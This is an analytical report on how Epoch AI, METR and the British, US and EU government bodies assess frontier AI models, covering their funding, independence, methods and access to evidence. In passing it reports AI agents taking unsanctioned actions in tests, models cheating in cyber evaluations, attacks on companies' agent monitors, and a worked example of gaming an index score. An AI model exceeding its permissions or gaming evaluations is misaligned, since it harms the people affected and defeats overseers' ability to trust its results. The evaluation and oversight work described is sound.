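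Epoch still works for the companies it assesses. Epoch AI's *Funders* shows that in 2026 OpenAI commissioned an audit of FrontierMath's data and work on the programs that check solutions to its open problems, while Google DeepMind commissioned an evaluation of its AI "co-mathematician". In the same year Epoch advised the EU AI Office, which supervises both companies. Advising a regulator while working for two of the companies it supervises creates the appearance of a conflict of interest, even if the advice is sound. Epoch says it looks for full editorial independence when it takes on work, and at least one paid job supports this. In 2025 xAI paid it to test Grok 4, and Epoch published a score of 2% on Tier 4.

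Most of Epoch's money comes from one donor. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropy formerly called Open Philanthropy, has given about $47.8 million since June 2022, including $22.7 million in October 2026. Epoch lists only donations of at least $70,000. The others with a stated amount add up to about $2.2 million, so Coefficient Giving accounts for roughly 96% of the total. Among the rest are:

| Donor | Amount |
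|---|---|
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $646,000 |
| Jaan Tallinn | $600,000 |
| Likith Govindaiah | $400,000 |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | $200,000 |

Epoch shares this reliance on philanthropies concerned about AI risk with other evaluators.

The page gives no amounts for client work, so readers can't calculate exactly how much of Epoch's income comes from developers. Epoch raised $10.3 million from donors and collaborators in 2025, and its listed donations for that year total almost $10 million. Client work was therefore probably a small part of its income that year, unless Epoch spread a multi-year grant over several years in its accounts. Epoch also invests some of its funds in AI and semiconductor shares, because gains would give it more money in the scenarios where it thinks its work matters most. These shares also give it a small financial stake in the growth it measures.

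### How Epoch builds its index

FrontierMath is also one of the benchmarks in the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch borrowed the index's statistical method from school testing, where examiners use it to compare pupils who took different exams. Epoch AI's *Methodology* and *Included benchmarks* describe the steps.

1. Epoch collects scores on 59 benchmarks. It rescales them so that random guessing earns zero and, where it knows how many questions are faulty, so that the best possible score is 100%. If someone has tested a model at several settings, Epoch takes the highest score.
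2. It keeps models released since 2023 that have at least four rescaled scores between 10% and 90%. Scores near 0% or 100% say little about how capable a model is.
3. It assumes that each model has a capability C, and that each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α, which sets how quickly scores rise as models improve. The expected score is 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))). A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%.
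4. A computer estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, looking for values that fit the scores. Because many models have taken overlapping sets of tests, the fit can work out which tests are harder without anybody ranking them by hand.
5. Epoch then stretches the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet gets 130 and GPT-5 gets 150, and publishes a range of uncertainty around every other model's figure.

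The benchmarks WeirdML and ARC-AGI have the same difficulty, 145.4, but slopes of 0.08 and 0.21, so a model at 150 on the same scale should score 59% on WeirdML and 72% on ARC-AGI. Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November 2026, which Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe as above the earlier trend for reasoning models.

Epoch runs 13 of the 59 benchmarks itself, takes 32 from outside leaderboards, and relies on developers' reported scores for the other 14. Most of those 14 are older language tests, such as MMLU and GSM8K, on which current models score so high that the results hardly affect their place in the index. If developers inflated these scores, the main effect would be to make older models look better and progress since then look slower.

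Developers can also influence Epoch AI's data in other ways. The outside leaderboards it uses include OpenAI's GDPval, and for some leaderboards it relies on the benchmark's creators to verify results that others submit. Epoch acknowledges that developers may pick flattering scores to report, but says its own tests and independent leaderboards reduce the effect because they publish results whatever the outcome.

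That does not stop a developer from training a model specifically for tests in the index. Suppose a new model should have an index score of 160 and has taken four tests, each with a difficulty of 160 and a slope of 0.1. It should score 50% on all of them. If its developer tunes it for one test and gets 75% there, without improving it elsewhere, the average rises to about 56% and the index score to roughly 162.5. When Epoch launched the index, 5 points corresponded to about a doubling of METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in skilled human working time, that a model completes half the time. The extra 2.5 points would therefore suggest the model could handle tasks about 40% longer. If the model had taken 20 similar tests instead of four, the same tuning would add only half a point. Developers can therefore raise a model's index score most easily just after launch, when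 it has few test results and officials are most likely to be asking about it.

Epoch says there is some evidence that developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, tune for benchmarks more aggressively than developers of closed models do. If so, the index may understate how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones. Many of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, so this matters to an official using the index to judge whether export controls on chips are working.

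Google DeepMind also helped to create the index's method. According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, the company funded the underlying paper, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), and some of its safety researchers worked on it. Epoch owns the index and publishes the code, so a sceptic can drop the developers' scores, or FrontierMath, and see whether the trend changes. Anthropic's own version, built from this code, adds private tests, and its scores are not directly comparable with Epoch's.

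### Open data and secret tests

Who paid matters less for the index, because outsiders can look up the source of each score and redo the calculation. They can't check FrontierMath in the same way, because Epoch has published 12 of its 338 problems and can't publish many more without spoiling the test. Outsiders could not have found most of the faulty answers or checked OpenAI's 25% score, and they learned about OpenAI's access because a contractor spoke up.

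Readers of a secret test depend heavily on knowing who owns it and who has seen the answers. Epoch could not disclose this in November 2024 because its contract left that decision to OpenAI. If Epoch had refused that clause, an official could have treated the December score as a company's result on its own test and waited for Epoch's measurement in April. The mathematicians could also have decided whether to write problems for OpenAI. Our World in Data's *Share of FrontierMath problems solved correctly by AI models* (2026) now republishes Epoch's scores with a note that OpenAI funded the benchmark and has exclusive access to part of it.

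## METR's reviews of Anthropic's claims about the speed of its own research

Epoch AI scores models from outside the companies. METR does too, but in 2026 it also reviewed companies' internal records and interviewed their staff. Outsiders can check the scores much more easily than the reviews. METR's best-known measure, the time horizon, comes from tests that METR runs with its own tasks, and a sceptic can reanalyse much of the data. But METR's reviews of how fast Anthropic's research is moving rely on evidence that only Anthropic could supply, and Anthropic kept most of the important evidence in the latest review unpublished.

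### The time horizon

METR calculates a model's time horizon in four steps.

1. It assembles software tasks, some of which take a person minutes and others many hours.
2. Skilled people attempt the tasks, and METR treats the average time of the successful attempts as the task's length.
3. An AI agent built on the model attempts the same tasks, and METR scores the results.
4. METR fits a curve showing how the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer, and reads off the length at which the rate is 50%.

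The curve has the same S shape as the one in the Epoch Capabilities Index, with the logarithm of the task's length in place of its difficulty. If a model's horizon is h, its chance of completing a task of length t is 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β), where β sets how sharply success drops as tasks get longer. A model with a four-hour horizon and a β of 1 would complete 80% of one-hour tasks and 20% of 16-hour tasks. The four hours are human working time, and the model may finish much sooner.

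METR used to estimate that horizons doubled about every seven months. For its 2026 update, it added longer tasks and removed flawed ones. *METR Time Horizons* puts recent growth in the updated figures at about tenfold a year, or a doubling about every three and a half months. It forecast that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) used a sizeable share of companies' computing budgets.

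METR's time horizons are imprecise. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* argued that METR's chart hid very wide margins of error and that METR had too few long tasks. It also wrongly claimed that METR had not tested models inside the commercial coding tools Claude Code and Codex. METR had done so and found no difference. A reader pointed out the mistake, and the post now carries a correction. A METR employee has responded to the other criticisms.

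*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. An error in those times as large as the usual spread between people would move horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, so a ten-hour horizon might really be four hours or 23. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. This makes sense, because timing every task at twice its true length would double every model's horizon without changing the growth rate.

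ErnestScribbler could not rule out one error that would affect the growth rate. If METR gave the hardest tasks to its most skilled people, those tasks would look shorter than they are, and the horizons of the newest models would be underestimated. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data to test this. An official checking a claim about the speed of progress mostly needs the growth rate, which has held up best.

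But METR can learn little from the time horizon about what companies are doing between releases. The time horizon is also getting harder to measure, because every human attempt at a 40-hour task takes 40 hours of a skilled person's work. METR has warned that the abilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure too. As its tests fall behind the best models, METR has more reason to ask developers for their records.

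### The terms of the Frontier Risk Report

METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) set out a plan to work regularly with each company to assess the risk of losing control of its AI systems, partly from information METR requested, and to combine the results into public assessments of the whole industry. The first, the Frontier Risk Report, came out in May 2026. For that report, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models, read the models' written reasoning and review non-public evidence.

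METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company then decided which of its non-public evidence METR could publish. A company could also leave the exercise without public notice. Companies that disliked their private reports had the most reason to leave, so a report on those that stayed could make the industry look safer than it is. METR lists Amazon and the other four as companies it has worked with on pilot risk assessments. Amazon's pilot may well have been separate, but under these terms readers can't tell whether any company dropped out.

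METR also acknowledged that its working relationships with the companies had influenced some of its judgement calls. This is evidence about its actual independence, whereas most evidence about evaluators' ties concerns the appearance of independence. Few evaluators admit to such influence. The admission gives officials reason to trust METR's candour a little more, but also to be a little more cautious about its closest judgement calls.

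### A survey that could not support its conclusion

Anthropic publishes risk reports arguing that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe, and METR has reviewed several of them. In March 2026, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found that Anthropic had generally represented its evidence clearly. METR was much more critical in May, when it reviewed the February report's section on automated research. In that section, Anthropic had argued that there was a very low risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field.

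Anthropic based part of its case on a survey of its staff about how they used the model. METR thought the survey was too small, its answer options too coarse and its framing poor, and pointed to its own research on how badly people judge such things. A small survey can miss a minority entirely. If 15 people answer and all say no, as many as 18% of all staff might still say yes. METR also found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a no.

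METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on its own tests of Opus 4.6 and on the lack of public reports, months after the release, that the model had automated a key field of research. METR said it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic without this outside evidence.

METR published two versions of this review, one of the report as it first received it and one that anticipated Anthropic's corrections, and told readers to rely on the original. Readers can therefore see what Anthropic would have said without a reviewer. But METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* says that Anthropic's argument depended heavily on unpublished internal tests and monitoring, and that METR did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave them out.

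### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's November assessment was much more extensive. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it at Anthropic, or roughly six person-months. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, training runs, staff numbers and AI use.

Accounts of METR's access at Anthropic differ, especially on whether METR could use unreleased models. *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) describes METR staff with company equipment, desks and internal tools. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) says METR did not have unrestricted access to unreleased models. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) gives the most specific account, reporting that METR saw scores for unreleased models but neither asked for nor received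 permission to try them.

These accounts are consistent if they describe different things. Anthropic announced the internal tools on 15 October, only two weeks before the assessment ended. METR had also tested Claude Opus 5.5 before its release, but that was a separate project, and it published the summary in September. So for the November assessment, METR took the unreleased models' scores from Anthropic's records and most likely did not run its own tasks on them as an independent check.

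Those scores come from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared how quickly the scores had risen since October 2025 with how quickly they rose from March 2024 to October 2025. For example, if the scores had risen 10 points a year in the earlier period and 19 points a year since, the ratio would be 1.9.

To include a model that was never released, METR needs a date for it. Brinsa notes that it could use the day the model became available to most Anthropic employees, which puts released and unreleased models on one timeline. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) argues that the internal models rule out the view that progress was steady apart from a single jump with Claude Mythos Preview. He thinks someone who looked only at public models could still believe this. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems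 build better AI systems.)

Several numbers came out of this work, and it is easy to confuse them.

| Speed-up | What it describes |
|---|---|
| 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) | Growth in Anthropic's index scores since October 2025, compared with the earlier period |
| 1.1 to 2.9 | The same comparison under other choices of analysis |
| 1.4 | The same comparison with all developers' models included |
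| 1.3 to 3 | The range of true speed-ups that would not surprise METR |
| 1.97 | METR's calculation from one of Anthropic's private indicators |

METR's range of 1.3 to 3 appears to express its uncertainty about the current pace of Anthropic's research, but the news article *UK Parliament Demands Anthropic Hand Over Unredacted METR Safety Report* (Faisal, 2026) presents it as a warning about how much further the pace could accelerate.

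METR offered two explanations for the gap between 1.9 and 1.4. Other companies may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does, in which case Anthropic's own trend is the better guide. Or Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the growth since. Even a 3-point error would matter. If the October 2025 models in the example above had scored 3 points higher, growth would have been about 12 points a year instead of 10 in the 19 months before and 16 instead of 19 in the year after, and the ratio would have been about 1.3 instead of 1.9.

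METR's wide range is therefore sensible, and officials who quote 1.9 should include it. The number also describes well-specified tasks that a program or another model can grade. METR says it is uncertain how results on these tasks relate to messier work, and that models now score near the top of many of Anthropic's benchmarks.

METR guessed that about 80% of the current acceleration was due to AI. It was confident that faster growth in computing power for training was not the cause, but thought factors other than AI had probably contributed in late 2025. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, although Anthropic's researchers saw "signs of life". METR found no bottleneck that would clearly stop the pace from rising further.

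According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, though its staff's worries about AI risk might have inclined them to find one. He also reports that Ryan Greenblatt, of Redwood Research, had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. If he is right, the result went against the expectations of at least some of the people most likely to share METR's outlook. Chan and Huamani report some disagreement within METR's team, and Brinsa attributes the "about twice as fast" judgement to most, but not all, of the staff involved.

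### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

Anthropic's public risk report in August had made a milder claim, that AI was speeding up research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Benzinga (2026) reported that Anthropic had lowered its confidence in that judgement because its most concrete tests no longer captured further improvement. A careful reader would have seen that the judgement was uncertain, but not how close to a factor of 2 Anthropic thought the speed-up was.

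METR had the private version of the report, in which Anthropic's central estimate was a speed-up of just below two, according to Brinsa. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

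The public sentence was defensible because the central estimate was below two, but it left out how close to two the estimate was, the fact an official would most want to know. Someone who read "not yet by a factor of 2" could reasonably have imagined 1.3 or 1.5, particularly as Anthropic had described the speed-up in April as "well short of" a doubling. The difference between 1.5 and 1.97 matters when a company's or government's safety policy sets a threshold near two.

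METR's headline finding contradicts Anthropic less directly than it seems to, because METR compared Anthropic's current progress with its past progress, while Anthropic compared its current research with what it could do without AI. METR's figures allow a rough conversion. If progress rose from 1 to 1.9 and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI added 0.72. Without that, progress would now be 1.18, so AI makes it about 1.6 times as fast. If AI was already speeding up progress by 10% in the earlier period, the speedup is about 1.7 times. It exceeds two only if progress rose to about 2.8, near the top of METR's interval.

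That calculation uses only METR's public numbers, and METR had seen more. The current pace may also be faster than the average since October 2025. But the calculation shows that an official can't use "twice as fast" to prove that Anthropic's August statement was false. The stronger evidence is the difference between Anthropic's public and private wording, which nobody outside the company could have found without access.

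METR formally concluded that Anthropic's July models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. Mowshowitz quotes a stronger view from Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher who describes the investigators as colleagues. From her reading of the assessment and Anthropic's safety policy, she thought the company seemed to have already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration". An official who follows METR's staff as well as its reports will therefore get a firmer view than the one METR published.

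For twelve weeks, from mid-August to 5 November, the public had only Anthropic's version. What officials heard depended on Anthropic, because the company could publish the less informative wording and METR could correct that wording only with the access Anthropic had given it.

### Who controlled the evidence

Brinsa writes that METR controlled its methods and conclusions while Anthropic controlled the evidence. Anthropic gave METR more evidence than METR had expected, but it could refuse individual requests and had the right to redact. METR could disclose whether its findings depended heavily on the missing material.

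These terms were better than METR had for another review a few weeks earlier. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could redact any part of that review or veto its publication. Anthropic redacted nothing, and its comments led to minor changes that did not alter METR's conclusions. Jurkovic and colleagues had worked only from Anthropic's internal risk report, under an older agreement, and METR expected different terms in future. Even an unused veto affects what readers can infer, because they would never have seen a review that Anthropic blocked.

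In November Anthropic made heavy use of its power to limit what METR could describe. METR lists important intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts among the things it saw but could not describe. An official can compare the index result with Epoch's public one, at least roughly, but can't check the 80% attributed to AI or the finding that nothing obvious stands in the way of further acceleration in the same way.

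METR wrote that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain. Another team given the same records could reasonably have reached a different figure, so METR's conclusions may matter more than they would if the evidence were clear-cut. Mowshowitz takes METR to be implying that the full case for acceleration is stronger than the published one. That may be right, but METR also listed reasons why the true figure could be lower, such as an unusually slow earlier period, and readers can't weigh those reasons against evidence they haven't seen.

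Anthropic's reason for the redactions, that the details could help other developers speed up, is serious. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, and that evaluators will instead share "evidence and reasoned conclusions" with the public. Three weeks later, the public received METR's conclusions but little of the evidence behind them.

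Anthropic also narrowed the investigation. METR had planned to check how the company divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic dropped this check midway, before METR had reached any conclusion. GAO warns auditors about this kind of interference with scope. The omission is significant, whatever the reason for it, because the check would have tested whether a company calling for a slowdown was using its computing power accordingly. Officials know about the omission because METR disclosed it.

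METR also disclosed that one team member had a conflict of interest, having discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. Auditors treat job talks with an organisation they are auditing as a threat to independence, because a candidate has a reason to please a possible employer. Declining the offer removes the future interest but not any influence during the talks. The review was a sensible safeguard, but the reviewer also worked for METR, which has an interest in staying on good terms with Anthropic. METR acknowledged that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies.

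### The case against METR

In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that AI companies give outside evaluators such as METR ongoing access similar to an employee's, and compared this to the supervisors that regulators place in banks. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) said flatly that it is not.

Gyges first objects to METR's social ties to AI companies. METR had disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of these companies, and that it works from Constellation, a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant this close to a client would have to step aside, and suggests that METR hire an accounting firm to review its conflicts of interest in public. Gyges also objects to METR's funding and its use of free tokens.

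The other objections are that METR is small and has little power over Anthropic. METR has told the press that it has about 35 employees, only some of whom evaluate models, while Anthropic employs thousands. A bank supervisor works for the government and can trigger penalties, but Anthropic can send METR's staff home at any time. Gyges thinks the comparison with banking is so misleading that it could weaken real oversight.

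METR has conceded part of this. In a statement quoted in *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, it said it had not meant to claim that it had audited anything or was providing meaningful oversight. It described its early work on GPT-4 and Claude as informal pilots, and said its priority was developing the science of evaluation. It says it takes no payment from the companies. For the November assessment, it used free tokens from Anthropic mostly to analyse data. It also accepted that the redactions left the public relying on its judgement more than would be ideal.

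METR's assessment appeared seven weeks after Gyges wrote, so it offers some test of the argument. METR reported that Anthropic's public account understated the acceleration, and it listed what the company had withheld. A decorative reviewer would probably have done neither, so the claim that METR can't be any kind of check looks too strong. But METR had no means of overruling the decisions to drop the computing check and make the redactions, which supports Gyges's point about power.

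The assessment is a weaker test of METR's willingness to displease Anthropic than it first appears, because its main finding supports Amodei. He had already said in September that AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI, and had used this to argue for slowing down. A harder test would be a finding that Anthropic's research was much slower than it had told investors, or that its safety work was getting less computing power than it had implied. The dropped check might have produced the finding about safety work.

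### Parliament asks for the full report

On 27 November Liam Byrne, who chairs the British House of Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade, asked Anthropic to give the committee, by 4 December, the full report that METR had seen. Faisal reports that Anthropic could instead explain each redaction.

Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland replied on the day of the deadline. In *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026) wrote that the company broadly agreed with METR's conclusions but would not provide the unredacted report or the missing information. White gave the general reason that the material was highly commercially sensitive and could accelerate other developers, but did not explain each redaction. White accepted that withholding the material "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called this a trade-off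 that the company was still assessing.

In *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, Byrne (2026) replied the same day and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. He argued that commercial sensitivity was a reason not to publish the material, but did not prevent Anthropic from showing it to a committee that has to judge the risks. He is right that this reason doesn't cover his request for a confidential copy, unless the company fears a leak. If Anthropic refuses again, MPs will know that it agrees with METR's conclusions but will have no evidence to judge whether either is right. Mowshowitz wants the US Congress to go further and subpoena the company, which would take the decision about access away from Anthropic.

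## Government testing bodies in Britain, the United States and the European Union

METR could not overrule Anthropic's redactions, and Byrne's committee is still waiting for the evidence behind them. The government testing bodies in Britain, the United States and the European Union ought to be in a stronger position, because taxpayers fund them and legislatures can give them powers that no nonprofit has. But the British and American bodies still need developers' consent to see unreleased models, and the EU's has had its legal powers for only four months.

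### Britain's AI Security Institute

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) gets models before release because developers choose to provide them. It had begun pre-release testing by February 2024. Late that year, it tested OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet jointly with its American counterpart. UK AISI describes its work with both companies as voluntary collaboration. It agreed a research memorandum with Google DeepMind in December 2025 and a partnership with Microsoft in May 2026. A memorandum of this kind normally records what both sides intend to do but does not bind them.

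The institute's access now goes beyond the models. In July 2026 it published early lessons from attacking the internal monitors that companies use to watch their own AI agents.

Outsiders can best judge what these agreements let the institute publish by looking at what it has published. According to UK AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, the institute spent its first two years mainly sharing results within government and with AI companies. Its trends report of December 2025 combined results from many models and deliberately avoided comparing particular models or developers, so officials in the British government could learn things that the report's readers could not.

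The institute has since published more results about named models, including some unfavourable to the developers. In September 2026, the month OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, it reported that in simulations Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, which reach a target through software it relies on, more often than earlier OpenAI models did. It also disclosed that AI agents in one of its own cyber tests had taken unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. These are good signs that the institute is independent in practice, but readers can't tell whether developers saw drafts or what the institute left out.

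The UK AI Security Institute's figures on the speed of progress come mostly from its own tests of more than 30 systems released up to October 2025. In late 2023, the best models completed fewer than 5% of software tasks that would take a person at least an hour. By mid-2025 they completed over 40%. In cyber security, the length of task that models could complete with a 50% success rate doubled about every eight months. The institute treats eight months as an upper bound, so progress may have been faster.

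Government staff ran these tests, so the results are a real check on what companies had reported. But they are less independent of METR's results than they look, because the institute calculated its cyber trend with METR's method. Its answer was close to METR's earlier estimate of seven months. Agreement between different sets of tasks is stronger evidence than repeating one result, but a flaw in the shared method would affect both results. The institute also relied on experts' estimates of how long its tasks take, whereas METR times people doing the work. If experts overestimate how long the hardest tasks take, the newest models will seem able to do longer tasks than they can, and progress will look too fast.

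In spring 2026 the institute reported that the doubling time had shortened and that recent models had exceeded its earlier trend. It has also published reasons for caution about such figures. Testers usually cap the computing power an agent may use on a task, and a low cap makes new models look weaker than they are. The institute found that raising the cap changed the scores and how fast the best models appeared to be improving. In July it reported that models had cheated in all of its cyber evaluations. Cheating makes models look stronger than they are if testers miss it.

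An official can use this work to check a claim that models on sale are improving quickly, but it is much less useful for judging how fast a company's own research is moving. The institute tests models on simplified AI research tasks, and in 2024 it paid Epoch AI to ask AI researchers how they expected their work to be automated. But its trends report has no data comparable to the staff numbers and training records that Anthropic showed METR.

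Many of the institute's senior people came from the companies it tests. By February 2024 it had recruited leaders from DeepMind and Oxford. Geoffrey Irving, its chief scientist, had worked at Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and Jade Leung, who became chief technology officer that spring, had also worked at OpenAI. The institute regards this as a strength. In *Our 2025 year in review*, its director, Beaumont (2025), praised a team with "direct experience of the frontiers of AI". Without such people, the institute probably could not have built its tests so quickly.

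### The American centre and Chinese models

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In May 2026 it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that allow testing before and after release. It said it had also renegotiated its earlier partnerships to reflect the commerce secretary's directives and the administration's AI plan. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on models that were still unreleased. Developers often supplied versions with safeguards reduced or removed, which lets testers measure capabilities that the safeguards would otherwise hide. Experts from other agencies could take part, and some testing could take place in classified settings.

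The results that CAISI has published in most detail are about Chinese models.

| Model tested | CAISI's main finding |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek models, 2025 | CAISI: behind US models in performance, cost, security and adoption |
| Kimi K2 Thinking, November 2025 | CAISI: the best Chinese model, but behind the leading US ones |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | CAISI: about eight months behind the best models |

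Two more assessments followed in July 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rated that Chinese model about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months before it. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covered a newer model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The Decoder reported that on 41 tasks that required a full working exploit, the leading US models succeeded on 20 and Kimi K3 on none. A model that succeeds on 7% of such tasks on average would fail all 41 about one time in 20, so luck can't explain a gap this wide.

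American models appear in these evaluations mainly for comparison. In late 2024 CAISI's predecessor published the tests of o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet that it ran jointly with the British institute, but little of the 40 or more evaluations that CAISI had counted by May 2026 is public.

One explanation is that the US government wants American models to lead and to be seen to lead, and politicians value CAISI for showing that they do. In June 2026 Senator Ted Budd wrote to the White House about reports that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its findings. In the letter, he praised CAISI's public comparisons with Chinese models and its research on security flaws in DeepSeek's models, which he said helped businesses "avoid unsafe Chinese platforms" (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026).

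The other explanation is access. Anyone can download an open-weight Chinese model, test it and publish the result without asking. CAISI gets unreleased American models under agreements with their developers, who would object if it published the models' weaknesses before launch. This probably explains some of the difference, but not all of it. CAISI could test American models once they are on sale, and the British institute, which also relies on voluntary access, has published results for GPT-5.5 and Claude Mythos Preview.

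CAISI's published numbers show no clear sign of bias. It found GLM-5.2's cyber abilities similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, which came out four months earlier. The British institute, using its own tests, put GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro four to seven months behind the best closed models in cyber security. CAISI would probably not have chosen a figure at the short end of that range if it had wanted to exaggerate the American lead. National interest is more likely to affect which results CAISI publishes than what the results are. Officials who read only the published results will learn much more about how far behind Chinese models are than about how quickly American ones are improving.

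CAISI released both July assessments after it was reportedly ordered to stop publishing, so the order evidently did not cover Chinese models at first. By November, the centre had stopped publishing its research, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News.

### Four changes at the top

CAISI has had trouble keeping a director. In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, and replaced him within days with Chris Fall. The department said it had decided to go another way (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*). The Washington Post, in an account repeated by MeriTalk, reported that the White House removed Burns after realising that he had worked for Anthropic. Fall resigned in July, and the director of NIST took over as acting head.

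Declining to put a former Anthropic researcher in charge of testing Anthropic could be a reasonable precaution. But Burns had also worked for OpenAI, and a concern about conflicts of interest would apply equally to both companies. If the Post is right, the department objected to the Anthropic job. It also had milder options, such as keeping Burns out of decisions about former employers.

The centre, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, has since moved closer to the president. In October, the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). They would report to Michael Kratsios, who runs the science policy office, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. A White House official said the reason was poor coordination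 with the Commerce Department.

Critics told the Associated Press that the centre's findings could now be altered or toned down in deference to the technology industry. Others thought that being near the president might bring the centre more attention and money. Nobody has shown that the White House changed a finding. GAO's test of appearance is easier to apply, and a reasonable outsider would have grounds to doubt a testing body whose staff report to officials with policies to defend, particularly when it has stopped publishing.

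### The August 2026 framework

President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, is the legal basis for a separate White House process for reviewing models before release. The order set up a classified process for measuring models' cyber abilities and authorised the director of the National Security Agency to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". It also called for a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to such models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The order ruled out using any of these measures to create a mandatory licence.

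The administration finished the framework by its August deadline. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that the companies at a White House meeting on 4 August, including Meta and Nvidia, agreed to the arrangement. Forlini (2026) noted that the White House decided not to publish the framework, so only a select group of companies knows the details.

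Most public knowledge of the contents comes from people who were briefed on them. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the framework:

- covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, without clearly defining either
- excludes open models
- requires secure storage and detailed logs of who uses a model during the review
- involves officials from across the administration instead of one agency

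The sources also said that the White House had encouraged companies to submit models close to release, not early versions. That timing suits a security review, but an official checking how fast a company is moving would see each model only shortly before the public does. METR saw scores for unreleased Anthropic models, and the framework may give the US government less information than METR had.

The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued for the framework's records under freedom of information law and reached an agreement with the administration in September. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the administration then declined to produce key documents.

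Voluntary access lets developers withhold flawed models, and secrecy makes this harder to see. Suppose developers build 20 models, five of them with a serious flaw, and submit all 15 sound models but only two of the flawed ones. Reviewers would find flaws in two of 17 models, or 12%, when the true share is 25%. Reviewers who know which models are missing can at least be suspicious of them. Members of Congress and allied governments can't, because they don't know which models the framework covers or who has taken part.

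### The EU's power to compel

The European AI Office, part of the European Commission, works under the EU's AI Act, which gives the Commission three tools for checking general-purpose AI models, the kind that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic sell.

1. Under Article 91, it can demand the documentation that the Act requires developers to keep, and any further information it needs to judge whether they comply. The AI Office may first open a structured dialogue with the company.
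2. Under Article 92, the Office can evaluate a model itself, after consulting a board of member states. It can do this when the documents are not enough to judge compliance, or to investigate a systemic risk, meaning one that could do large-scale harm across the EU. The Commission can demand access through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code, and can appoint outside experts to do the testing.
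3. Under Article 101, it can fine a developer that refuses, or that supplies misleading information, up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with sales of €30 billion the limit would be €900 million.

The enforcement provisions took effect on 2 August 2026 (Enterprise DNA, 2026). Four months is too little time for the Office to have built much of a record, especially as the Act steers it to request documents before testing a model.

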